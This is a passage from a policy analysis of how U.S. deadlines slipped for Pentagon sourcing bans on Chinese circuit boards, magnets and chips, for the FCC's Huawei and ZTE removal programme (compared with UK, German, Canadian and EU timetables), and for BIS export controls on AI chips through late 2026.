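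Ordinary rulemaking can no longer meet the 1 January deadline. Comments closed on 31 August, 123 days before it, and the usual formal steps take 255 to 300 days. Even if the Pentagon had finished a draft on the day comments closed, the rule would have started to bind contractors between mid-May and late June 2027. If ITI then got its 36 months, the ban would reach commercial products in mid-2030, about seven and a half years after the original date.

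### Three other bans with dates

Congress has passed several similar bans on what the Pentagon and other agencies may buy, and in December 2026 each ban's date relied on a different kind of text.

| Ban | Law | First date | Date in December 2026 | Text that applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Section 841, fiscal 2021 | 1 January 2023 | 1 January 2027 | Advance notice only, 2 July 2026 |
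| Magnets and certain metals, from the mine onwards | Section 844, fiscal 2021 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Final rule, 30 May 2024 |
| Contracts with listed Chinese military companies | Section 805, fiscal 2024 | 30 June 2026 | In force since its date | Memo, 29 June 2026 |
| Those companies' goods, bought through other sellers | Section 805, fiscal 2024 | 30 June 2027 | Unchanged | The memo does not cover it |
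| Certain Chinese semiconductors | Section 5949, fiscal 2023 | 23 December 2027 | Unchanged | Proposed rule, 17 February 2026 |

#### Magnets

The magnet ban slipped even though the Pentagon had a rule. The ban covers samarium-cobalt and neodymium magnets, tantalum, and tungsten powder and alloys, according to a list from the law firm Pillsbury that predates Congress's amendment in the fiscal 2026 act. Until the end of 2026, the ban applies only to materials melted or produced in one of the four countries. In Section 844, Congress extended it to mining, refining and separation, stages where a magnet maker in Japan or Europe may still depend on China. The U.S. Code (2022) set this extension to start on 1 January 2026.

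The Department of Defense proposed the rule in its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023). Congress then delayed the start by a year in Section 854 of the act for fiscal 2024, and the Department of Defense (2024) adopted the new date in its final rule. It finished that rule 19 months before the original deadline, so the rulemaking did not delay the ban. A shortage of mines and refineries outside China is a more likely cause. The narrower ban stayed in force throughout, so the year's delay did less harm than a year without any ban would have.

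#### Chinese military companies

Section 805, which bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies on its own list of Chinese military companies, only just started on time. In January 2024 the Pentagon told a drafting team to report on a proposed rule by 27 March of that year, according to a list of open rules from the Department of Defense (2024). On 29 June 2026, one day before the ban began, contracting officers instead received a class deviation, a memo that tells them to use a text that differs from the published regulations. The Pentagon can issue one with immediate effect. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), also from Wiley, explains that the Pentagon was already using class deviations to rewrite its purchasing rules and planned to take public comments afterwards.

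The memo keeps the 30 June date but drops much of the ban's scope. It forbids the Pentagon to award, renew or extend contracts with listed companies from that date, though it exempts every contract signed earlier, "including when such contracts are modified, extended, or renewed". The ban on renewals can therefore apply only to contracts signed later, which the ban on awards should already have stopped. The memo also exempts components, so a listed company can still supply parts for another firm's product.

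The list had grown to 188 companies by June, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, as Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reported. Probably few of them sold directly to the American military, which would have made it easier to start the Section 805 ban on time. Alibaba went to court, and on 5 July a federal judge in California suspended a related ban as it applied to the company. That ban, which also started on 30 June, stops the Pentagon from contracting with firms that employ the same lobbyists as a company on the list. The Pentagon still treats Alibaba as a military company for all other purposes, so Section 805 still applies to it.

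#### Semiconductors

The semiconductor ban has the most time left. Section 5949 will bar federal agencies from buying products and services that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. The FAR Council published a proposed rule on 17 February 2026 (DLA Piper, *FAR proposed rule would prohibit certain semiconductor products and services*, 2026), 674 days before the ban starts. Comments arrived in April. The remaining steps, a second White House review and the wait before the rule takes effect, usually take about 105 days, so the Council could spend more than a year answering the comments and still finish in time.

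The proposal also uses a lighter method than the Pentagon did for boards. Contractors would make a reasonable inquiry into their supply chains, as under Section 889, and report a banned chip within 72 hours of finding it. In comments summarised in PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, still called the draft too broad in practice. The proposal covers only parts of Section 5949, so even a final rule issued on time could leave other parts unimplemented.

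### What a date does without a rule

If no rule on boards exists on 1 January 2027, the ban will still be law. It binds the Secretary of Defense, who "may not acquire a covered printed circuit board from a covered nation", and the contracting officers who act for him. It does not directly bind contractors. A company becomes answerable when it signs a contract with a clause about boards. Without that clause, it makes no declaration about its boards and breaks no promise by delivering a radio with a Chinese one, so the government has nothing to sue over.

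The contracting officer then may not buy the board, but no contract term lets her ask where it came from. She also has to settle questions that a rule would normally answer, such as whether the Secretary acquired the board before or after the ban began if the Pentagon ordered the radio in November 2026 and received it in February 2027. The Section 805 memo dealt with this by exempting older contracts, but the board statute has no equivalent provision. A lenient officer might even argue that buying a radio from an American firm is not a purchase "from a covered nation". That argument is weak, since the definition covers boards as components, but it could survive for a while if nobody has written the rule.

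The Pentagon could leave each buying office to write its own clause, which the FAR Council wanted to avoid in 2020. The Secretary could sign waivers, but he would first have to determine in writing, among other things, that the boards raise no significant national security concerns about counterfeiting. Or the Pentagon could issue another class deviation in the last days of December. A deviation looks the most likely, because the Pentagon issued one for Section 805 six months earlier and can do so without waiting for anyone else.

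The comparison is imperfect because Section 805 only requires a contracting officer to check a company's name against a list, while the ban on boards requires tracing a part through several layers of suppliers. A December memo could repeat the statutory definitions and ask for a declaration, but the Pentagon could hardly add the whole certification system in a few weeks. The ban would then start on its date with a self-declaration like the one in Section 889, and the stricter checks would follow whenever the Pentagon finished the rule. On that forecast, the delay in the basic ban stays at 48 months while the delay in the tracing requirements keeps growing.

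Contractors have to act before they know which of these will happen. Redstone GCI advised subcontractors to examine their own supply chains now. Asking suppliers where they make their boards costs little and is useful under any version of the rule. Paying for certificates is riskier, because the Pentagon may still change the standards. Many firms will presumably ask their suppliers but put off buying certificates, then tell the Pentagon, truthfully, that they can't meet the standards in time. Even some supporters of the ban seem to expect a soft start. The PCBAA column told manufacturers that Congress had required the Pentagon "to have a plan by Jan. 1, 2027", but the statute requires the purchases to stop on that day.

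Congress could still move the date. In early December 2026 it was considering the defence act for fiscal 2027, and there was no clear sign that the act would change any of the dates in the table. Huxiu's October article describes a bill to give tax credits to buyers of American boards, but none to postpone the ban, and ITI had taken its request for 36 months to the Pentagon. This is weak evidence, because sponsors can add a postponement late in the negotiations. But Congress moved the dates for boards and magnets at least a year ahead, in acts passed in December 2021 and December 2023. If this act postponed either January date, it would do so with only days or weeks to spare.

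## Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from telecom networks

Unlike the circuit board ban, the American programme for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from telecom networks had its rules in place before its first deadlines, but it ran short of money. Congress first provided 38 percent of the approved cost, and by the time it authorised the rest, the original deadlines had passed. The regulator set a new deadline of 8 May 2026, which fewer than half of the projects met.

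### Who takes part, and when the year starts

Congress created the programme, known as "rip and replace", in an act that became law on 12 March 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2023), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, has to keep a list of equipment that threatens national security and run a fund that pays for replacing it.

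Telecom providers with ten million customers or fewer can apply for reimbursement, according to the rule as reposted in CustomsMobile's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*. This limit excludes the national carriers. Many participants are small rural operators, but others include a Texas school district, Northern Michigan University and Gogo, which provides wireless service to aircraft.

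A participant must remove all the Huawei and ZTE equipment it listed in its application, replace it and dispose of the old units. It has one year from the FCC's first payment, however little of the bill that payment covers. The FCC reimburses reasonable invoices but won't pay for work done after the deadline, according to its *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026).

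The same act sets the test for an extension, and the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order of 1 May, explains how the agency applies it. The FCC can give up to six more months to a participant that can't finish "due to no fault of such recipient". The participant has to name the obstacle, show how it caused the delay, describe what it did to limit the damage and explain how it will meet the new date. Late suppliers, slow permits, storms and customers who won't let technicians in can all qualify. The FCC can also extend everyone's deadline by six months if there isn't enough replacement equipment.

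The test is whether the operator is at fault for the delay. The FCC doesn't have to consider how much Chinese equipment remains or how sensitive its location is. An operator with hundreds of Huawei radios left can therefore pass if its supplier was late, but one that forgot a single router can't.

### How the shortfall used up the first deadline

Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December 2020, before any operator had applied. The FCC later approved $4.98 billion in costs, which left the programme $3.08 billion short, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). In July 2022 the agency divided the available money, giving priority to participants with two million customers or fewer. Each of these received 39.5 percent of its approved costs, while Level 3 Communications, which was outside that group, received nothing.

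An operator with a $10 million project could therefore count on $3.95 million. It couldn't always convert just 39.5 percent of its network, because some networks only work as a whole. Gogo, for example, says it can't run its old and new networks at the same time and must switch the whole country over at once. Viaero Wireless, a rural operator based in Colorado, told the FCC that it "simply cannot complete" its project without more money, according to PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear*.

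Operators couldn't wait for Congress either, because they had one year from approval to collect a first payment, and that payment started the one-year term. All the original terms therefore ended by July 2024, some of them in 2023. WorldCell Solutions' term was due to end on 24 November 2023, but in an October order the FCC (2023) extended it to May 2024 and gave four other operators more time.

Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024 as a Treasury loan. The FCC has to repay it from an auction of wireless licences, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*. The agency borrowed the money in March 2025 and raised the smaller participants' funding to 100 percent of their approved costs in April. It made the first payments from the new money on 8 May 2025. Those payments started a new one-year term, which moved the deadline to between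 22 months and nearly three years after the original ones.

The funding shortfall explains only part of the delay. By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than the $1.9 billion Congress provided in 2020. The shortfall still mattered, because operators file claims after doing the work, and a small operator won't order a complete network until somebody has promised to pay for all of it. But the smaller participants then had full funding for a year, and most projects still weren't finished at the end of it.

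That year is the best available test of the original timetable. Operators had all the money and had already done up to three years of partial work, yet they completed only about 40% of projects within the time Congress had set. If Congress had fully funded the program in 2022, the first deadlines would probably still have slipped, but by months rather than years.

### What happened on 8 May 2026

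The FCC wanted operators to treat the new date as firm. In December 2025 it told Congress that it expected extension requests to decline now that participants had the money (FCC, *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report*, 2025). But in February the Competitive Carriers Association told the FCC chairman's legal adviser that its members could not meet the deadline and that rural customers might lose service (Broadband Breakfast, *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline*, 2026).

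On 31 March the FCC refused extension requests from WorldCell and the Waxahachie school district in Texas "without prejudice", so both could apply again. WorldCell did so three weeks later with more detail about a global shortage of memory chips, and the FCC gave it until 31 August. The refusals were therefore weaker evidence of a tougher stance than Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026) suggested.

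The appendix to the 1 May order listed 27 participants, including WorldCell, although Neenan (2026), in *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, counted 26. Four more participants got extensions on 10 June, a month after their deadline had passed, for reasons given in the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026). The FCC counts each approved application as a separate project, so some participants have several.

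| Date of decision | Participants given more time | Projects | New deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | 27 | 65 | 6 August to 8 November 2026 |
| 10 June 2026 | 4 | 5 | 8 August or 8 November 2026 |
| 3 September 2026 | 4, all for the second time | 4 | 8 November 2026 to 8 March 2027 |

The first two rows cover 70 of the programme's 126 projects, or 56 percent. Viaero has 22 of them. The extensions lasted three to six months.

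By 15 June operators had certified that 53 of the 126 projects were complete, up from 13 in December. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares the two figures, but the increase overstates what operators did in those six months. Some operators had certified their projects as finished before the new money arrived. The FCC let them use the money for additional work and required a new certificate at the end, so the December count was lower than the previous one. The 53 finished projects and the 70 with extensions account for nearly all of the 126.

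The finished projects seem to be mostly the smaller ones. Operators had completed 42 percent of the projects by June, but the FCC had approved claims for only 30 percent of the $4.98 billion. Late invoices could explain part of the gap, since participants had 120 days after their deadline to file them.

#### Level 3

Level 3 has a separate deadline. In April 2025 the FCC approved its applications, using the money left over from the loan to cover 29.79 percent of its approved costs, a smaller share than the rural operators had in 2022. The first payment didn't reach Level 3 until 27 May 2026, so its one-year deadline is 27 May 2027. The company is presumably better able to pay the difference itself, but if it can't, its deadline is likely to slip as the rural operators' deadlines did.

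### What held up the remaining projects

In their latest updates, about 35 percent of participants reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 percent in the December report. The share reporting labour shortages rose from 9 to 15 percent, and the share reporting weather problems rose from 4 to 15 percent. Conditions may have worsened less than these figures suggest, because operators with easy projects stop filing updates once they finish, leaving difficult cases as a larger share of the total.

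Individual requests explain the delays better than the percentages do. Northern Michigan University was waiting for steel for three towers and found that every other supplier would take even longer. Pine Telephone's vendor had chosen a core router that didn't work with the rest of the network. Hotwire Communications needed access to the homes of customers who didn't answer its messages.

Union Telephone had 115 sites on federal, Tribal or other government land. It said permits there typically took 15 months, longer than the one-year term, and that some had taken 30 or even 51. An operator in that position could have had all its money, workers and equipment on the first day and still missed the deadline. Two other operators could not work on a tower because of a migratory bird's nest.

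Some of the shortages came from the construction of AI data centres. Viaero reported delays for power distribution units and blamed demand from data centres and other AI infrastructure. NfinityLink, a small provider, had to find a new vendor for its core network equipment, which may take up to 12 months to deliver because data centre builders are buying so much of it. Government programmes to extend broadband also competed with the removal work for tower crews in Illinois and mobile cell units across the country.

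Two participants, Flat Wireless and SI Wireless, said the FCC had put their reimbursements on hold and that they couldn't finish without the money. Both got extensions to 8 November.

#### Removed but not yet replaced

A participant misses its deadline if any part of the job is unfinished, even if it has removed all the Chinese equipment. Advantage Cellular had removed everything but needed three more pieces of replacement equipment, which it could install in a few days. Southern Ohio Communication Services had removed and replaced all of its equipment but was waiting for a price from a disposal firm.

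At least six of the 31 participants with extensions had already removed all their Huawei and ZTE equipment. Their delays affect rural coverage and paperwork, but the mandate's security purpose has mostly been achieved for them. The completion count therefore makes the programme look further behind on security than it is. The number of Huawei and ZTE units still carrying traffic would be a better measure.

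Viaero promised to remove all Huawei equipment from its towers and network by the end of 2026, but its extended deadline was 8 November. Unless it worked faster than planned, it would need another extension for all 22 projects.

### Extensions that led to more extensions

In May and June the FCC wrote that it expected participants to finish within the extended terms. Eight of the 31 had new deadlines on or before 8 September. Four of those eight got a second extension, according to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (3 September 2026).

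The reasons were similar to those in the spring. Country Wireless lost its certified tower crew and couldn't get another before September. Copper Valley Wireless, in Alaska, had removed all its old equipment but still needed two other companies to help connect two gateways. NfinityLink got until 8 March 2027. If its new vendor really needs 12 months, that date will slip too.

The other 23 participants hold 62 projects, about half of the programme, and their deadlines fell between 31 October and 8 November. If they needed more time as often as the first eight did, 11 or 12 of them would ask for second extensions. The first eight are a small sample, but they had short extensions and were supposed to be the closest to finishing, which would make the other 23 more likely to need extra time.

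Operators with extensions must explain in each quarterly update how they are solving the problem they cited and when they will finish. The FCC repeated this requirement in August in *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of Their September 28, 2026* (2026). The agency must report to Congress every 180 days. Its next report, due around 12 December 2026, should show how many participants met the November deadlines.

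Penalties are light for participants that keep requesting extensions properly. The FCC can make an operator repay everything it has received, but two cases from 2026 involved far smaller amounts. In May, three weeks after giving Stealth Communications a six-month extension, the agency proposed fining it $14,000 for keeping inspectors out of two sites. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that a provider serving Utah agreed in October to pay $11,000 after it couldn't confirm that it had properly destroyed its Huawei equipment. The rule that late work isn't reimbursed is probably a much stronger incentive to finish on time, and it also gives operators a strong reason to request an extension before their time runs out.

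### An import ban in the same month

In June 2026, operators were still asking for more time to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. By the end of the month, the FCC was extending its import ban on the equipment to cover older models as well as new ones, according to Deng (2026), in *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear*, and Li (2026), in *US widens China tech ban to include legacy Huawei, ZTE equipment*.

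The import ban doesn't require operators to remove installed equipment, so it doesn't depend on a fund. It can make removal harder for a while, because operators waiting for new radios may need spare parts for the old ones. Difficulty getting those parts may also lead operators outside the programme to replace their equipment sooner.

### Four other removal timetables

Britain, Germany, Canada and the European Union have all tried to set removal dates without an American-style fund.

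| Place | First removal dates | Change | Legal force | Who pays | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One year from first payment, so 2023 to July 2024 | Reset to 8 May 2026, then extended case by case | Act of Congress and FCC rules | Federal government, up to the approved cost | 53 of 126 projects finished in June |
| United Kingdom | Network core by 28 January 2023, all 5G by the end of 2027 | Core moved to 31 December 2023 | Binding direction with fines | Operators | Main date is a year away |
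| Germany | 5G core by the end of 2026, key management systems by the end of 2029 | Replaced a stricter draft from 2023 | Contracts between the government and operators | Operators | First date is weeks away |
| Canada | 5G by 28 June 2024, 4G by the end of 2027 | The bill behind the dates died in January 2025 | Policy statement | Operators | Doubts about Bell and Telus |
| European Union | None | A proposed 36-month limit, which member states want to loosen | Voluntary guidance so far | Operators, unless a state helps | Under negotiation |

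#### United Kingdom

In January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the network core, the central part that routes traffic and manages users, and to cap its share of the rest at 35 percent. Operators had three years to comply. Then the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its equipment. That July, ministers told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after December 2020 and to remove all of it by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the decisions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

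Ministers had no power to enforce these dates until Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021. In October 2022 they issued a binding direction to 35 operators, who face fines of up to 10 percent of turnover for disobeying it. The direction kept the 2027 date but gave operators 11 more months to remove Huawei equipment from their core networks, because the pandemic and supply problems had delayed some of them. BT missed even the later date. It had estimated its costs at about £500 million, and the government did not offer to share them.

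#### Germany

The German interior ministry drafted a plan in 2023 that would have limited Chinese equipment to a quarter of the radio network by October 2026. Operators objected to the cost and the risk to service. In July 2024 the government instead agreed contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators promised to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. They also promised to replace the two firms' critical management systems in the radio and transport networks by the end of 2029, but they can keep the antennas.

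The first date should be easy to meet, since the operators had largely chosen other suppliers for their 5G cores before they signed. The second covers the software that controls the equipment, where the government saw much of the danger. The agreement exempts much of what the 2023 draft covered, but it hadn't missed any of its own deadlines by early December 2026 because none had arrived yet.

#### Canada

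Canada announced its deadlines in a policy statement in May 2022. Operators were to stop buying Huawei and ZTE equipment for 4G and 5G that September, remove their existing 5G equipment by 28 June 2024 and remove 4G equipment by the end of 2027. The government planned to make these deadlines binding through Bill C-26, which ruled out compensation. The 2024 deadline passed before the bill became law, and the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The government reintroduced the measure as Bill C-8 in June 2025.

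The 5G deadline mattered less than it appears to because the big operators had picked European and South Korean 5G suppliers before the statement. The 4G deadline is harder to meet because Bell and Telus share much of their radio network and built a good deal of it with Huawei equipment. In December 2026 there were doubts about whether they would meet their obligations. They have to pay for the work themselves, and they have known since 2022 that the government lacked the power it planned to use against them.

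#### European Union

The EU first responded in January 2020 with its 5G "toolbox", which recommended that governments restrict high-risk suppliers but gave no removal date. By June 2023, only 10 of the 27 member states had used powers to restrict those suppliers. The European Commission has since proposed a law that would give operators 36 months to remove equipment from listed high-risk suppliers. Member states have asked for a more flexible deadline.

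The states are asking for flexibility on the 36-month deadline before the law has passed, which makes this the earliest kind of slip in this record. Some have good reasons, because an operator that bought most of its radios from Huawei has much more equipment to replace than one that bought a few, and a single deadline treats them alike. But flexibility would also help the governments that did least after 2020. Even if the states accepted the 36 months and the law passed in 2027, removal wouldn't be due until 2030, ten years after the toolbox.

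### Which country has kept its dates best

Britain has the best record so far of keeping to its deadlines. Ministers kept the 2027 removal deadline when they made it binding in 2022, and the extension for the network core was 11 months, compared with at least 22 months for the American deadlines. Germany and Canada have formally moved fewer deadlines, but Germany's are still in the future and Canada's first one was not legally binding.

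Britain's long timetable probably helped most. Operators had almost seven and a half years from the announcement to the final date, compared with one year for American participants, so they could replace much of the equipment when it was due for renewal anyway. The British work also fell mainly to a few large companies that could pay for it, so it didn't depend on a vote for more money. The fines gave those companies a reason to plan, although BT's missed deadline suggests that fines can't keep a project on schedule when the engineering runs late.

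The American approach would have been hard to avoid for operators in rural Alaska or on the Navajo Nation, where nobody but the government was likely to pay for new towers. Whether a deadline is met is also a poor guide to how soon the equipment comes out. If the latest extensions hold, the smaller American participants will finish by March 2027 and Level 3 by the end of May. British operators may lawfully keep Huawei equipment in their 5G networks until the end of 2027, seven months later.

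## How controls on AI chips have held up since 2022

Companies comply with an export control by not shipping something, which takes no tower crew, permit or grant. Nearly all the American controls on AI chips since 2022 have taken effect on or before the date BIS set, but several didn't last. In 2025 BIS abandoned one control two days before exporters had to comply with it, let Nvidia resume sales that BIS had stopped three months earlier, and suspended a third control after six weeks. A year later BIS was adding new controls, and Congress was close to passing more.

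### The first controls and the chips that avoided them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China. BIS also restricted equipment for making chips and some of the work that Americans did for Chinese chip factories. The chip controls took effect on 21 October, and BIS dealt with public comments afterwards.

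BIS identified an advanced chip by its computing speed and by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 in place of the A100, which they could no longer buy. The two chips were much the same, except that the A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, below the 600 that triggered the licence requirement.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed and relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The licence requirement for data centre chips starts at 4,800.

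BIS had planned to give exporters 30 days' notice of the new test. Within a week, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to apply the requirement to its data centre chips immediately. By contrast, every change to the dates of the sourcing bans and removal mandates was a delay. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with about 15 percent of the H100's speed.

Both controls took effect on time, but for about a year Chinese firms could lawfully buy a chip close to the one BIS wanted to deny them, because BIS had set the threshold in the wrong place and took that long to change it. A forecaster who checks only whether controls start on time would miss this problem.

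The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls twice more before President Biden left office. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. In January 2025 it told chip factories to presume that advanced chips they make for outside designers are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. According to the Federal Register, that rule took effect on 16 January, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

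### The AI Diffusion Rule

Exporters never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest control that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and made it effective from 13 January. But it gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most provisions, and a full year for a few others (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

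The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also covered model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that this part applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers keep the weights private. According to the law firm Steptoe, these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

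The licensing policy depended on where the chips were going:

- Exports to 19 low-risk destinations would have been mostly unrestricted.
- BIS would in effect have prohibited exports to 25 embargoed destinations, including China.
- Every other country could have received chips up to a limit.

On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, promised a strategy to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. Several large American technology firms had complained that the limits would hurt their sales without addressing the security problem, though other AI companies publicly supported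 the rule.

BIS kept its controls on China in place that day and issued guidance warning companies worldwide that using certain advanced Chinese chips could break American law, because the makers had probably relied on American technology without permission. It also listed eleven warning signs that a buyer might be passing chips on to China.

#### Whether the four months mattered

The same agency issued the Diffusion Rule and the rule for chip factories in the same week. The factories had about two weeks to comply, and their rule is still in force. Exporters had four months to prepare for the Diffusion Rule, 115 days of which fell under the new president, and the government withdrew it before they had to comply. If the compliance date had been 31 January, the rule would have started, and withdrawing it would have meant stopping licensing that was already under way.

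The Diffusion Rule might have been withdrawn even with a shorter compliance period. It limited sales to friendly countries and angered American companies, while the factory rule was aimed at Chinese designers. A long compliance period gives opponents more time, but the number of opponents a rule has probably matters more.

#### Repeal after 18 months

The withdrawal took effect in practice at once, but the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had promised not to enforce, stayed in the regulations for about 18 months after the announcement. BIS put a formal rescission on the government's rulemaking agenda in 2025 and completed it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that until then nobody could be sure which parts of the rule still applied, since some of them only restated older guidance.

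BIS removed most of the rule, including the controls on model weights. It kept an exception for chips sent abroad for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

In the same document, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it judged that buyers there were unusually likely to pass chips on. That judgment supports part of the case for the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports to all five countries, but it isn't evidence that the rule's limits on countries such as Poland and Switzerland were worthwhile. The new requirement is looser than the rule because it exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter reports the sales.

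### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List names foreign companies that can't receive American goods without a licence. Until 29 September 2025, BIS generally applied the restrictions only to the named companies, so a listed firm could set up a subsidiary and keep buying through it. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect that day, automatically extended them to any company at least half owned by listed firms, directly or through other companies.

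BIS suspended it after 42 days, on 10 November, under a trade deal with China. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the suspension to last a year and included instructions for restoring the restrictions on 10 November 2026, so BIS would have had to act to stop the rule from returning.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November, keeps the affiliates rule suspended until 10 January 2027. The rule was due to return automatically when the suspension ended, but the Bureau could move that date with a short notice and without asking for comments.

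China made matching extensions on the day the American notice came out. It suspended its export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026), along with its measures against 11 organisations on a separate list (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry said it was carrying out an agreement the two governments reached at trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also linked the American extension to the trade truce.

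The administration gave no security reason for the suspension. In 2025 BIS said only that it would keep evaluating American interests concerning the unlisted affiliates. The argument for suspending the rule is that the United States got relief from Chinese restrictions in return, and that exporters struggle to trace who owns Chinese companies. Against that, it can be argued that a listed company can again buy through a subsidiary, and that China can now expect to bargain over the rule every few months.

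BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications. That small number probably understates how much trade the rule affected, because many sellers would have stopped dealing with a subsidiary rather than apply for a licence.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for the most advanced AI chips than for other goods. Exporters already need a licence to sell these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, whether or not BIS has listed the company. The rule would have had the most effect on goods that this requirement doesn't cover, such as ordinary components and some chipmaking equipment.

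### The H20 and the H200

#### Three months without the H20

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though Nvidia had designed the chip to stay below the limits. According to Nvidia, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. BIS needed no new rule, because it can impose a licence requirement by writing to a company directly, as it had done with Nvidia in August 2022.

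About three months later the administration assured Nvidia it could resume shipments, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Critics replied that the H20's fast memory makes it good at running finished models, which matters more as developers let models work longer on each answer. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China, whereas no sourcing ban paid the government for granting exceptions.

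#### Licences for the H200

The H200 has more memory than the H100 and about the same computing speed, which puts it far above the 2023 threshold. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS published the rule allowing this. BIS used to presume that it would refuse export license applications for these sales, but it now considers them case by case if the applicant meets extra security requirements.

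The House Foreign Affairs Committee made the scale of the approvals public on 19 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, BIS had approved 879,868 chips by 11 May in response to 21 applications. These were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The two companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, so BIS approved about 26 percent of them.

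| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Other companies with Chinese ties | 607,868 |
| Total | 879,868 |

The Pentagon has listed all four named companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Since 30 June it has been unable to sign contracts with companies on that list, so it may not buy from Alibaba, while another department had agreed to let Alibaba buy 75,000 AI chips. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, because the ban protects the Pentagon's own supply chain and an export licence depends on what the buyer might do with the chips. But the approvals are hard to reconcile with BIS's stated purpose for its controls, which was to keep advanced computing from supporting China's military.

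BIS answered that it had been open with Congress about both approvals and rejections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that older chips needed no further restrictions, saying "The proper chip restrictions are in place." Nvidia said it had made only limited shipments, under strict conditions, and had since stopped shipping the H200 to China despite the approvals. Chinese companies therefore received at most 879,868 chips under those licences by May, and may have received far fewer.

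The licences count as waivers, and so as slips, even though licensing is part of how an export control works. Slips are measured against the general prohibition, and until January 2026 the policy was to refuse licences. The 26 percent figure is only a rough measure of these waivers, because companies that expect to get part of what they ask for may ask for more than they need.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

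Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips that it was barred from buying. BIS had advised in January 2009 that offering computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In May 2025 BIS warned that selling chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but it did not restrict ordinary commercial rental.

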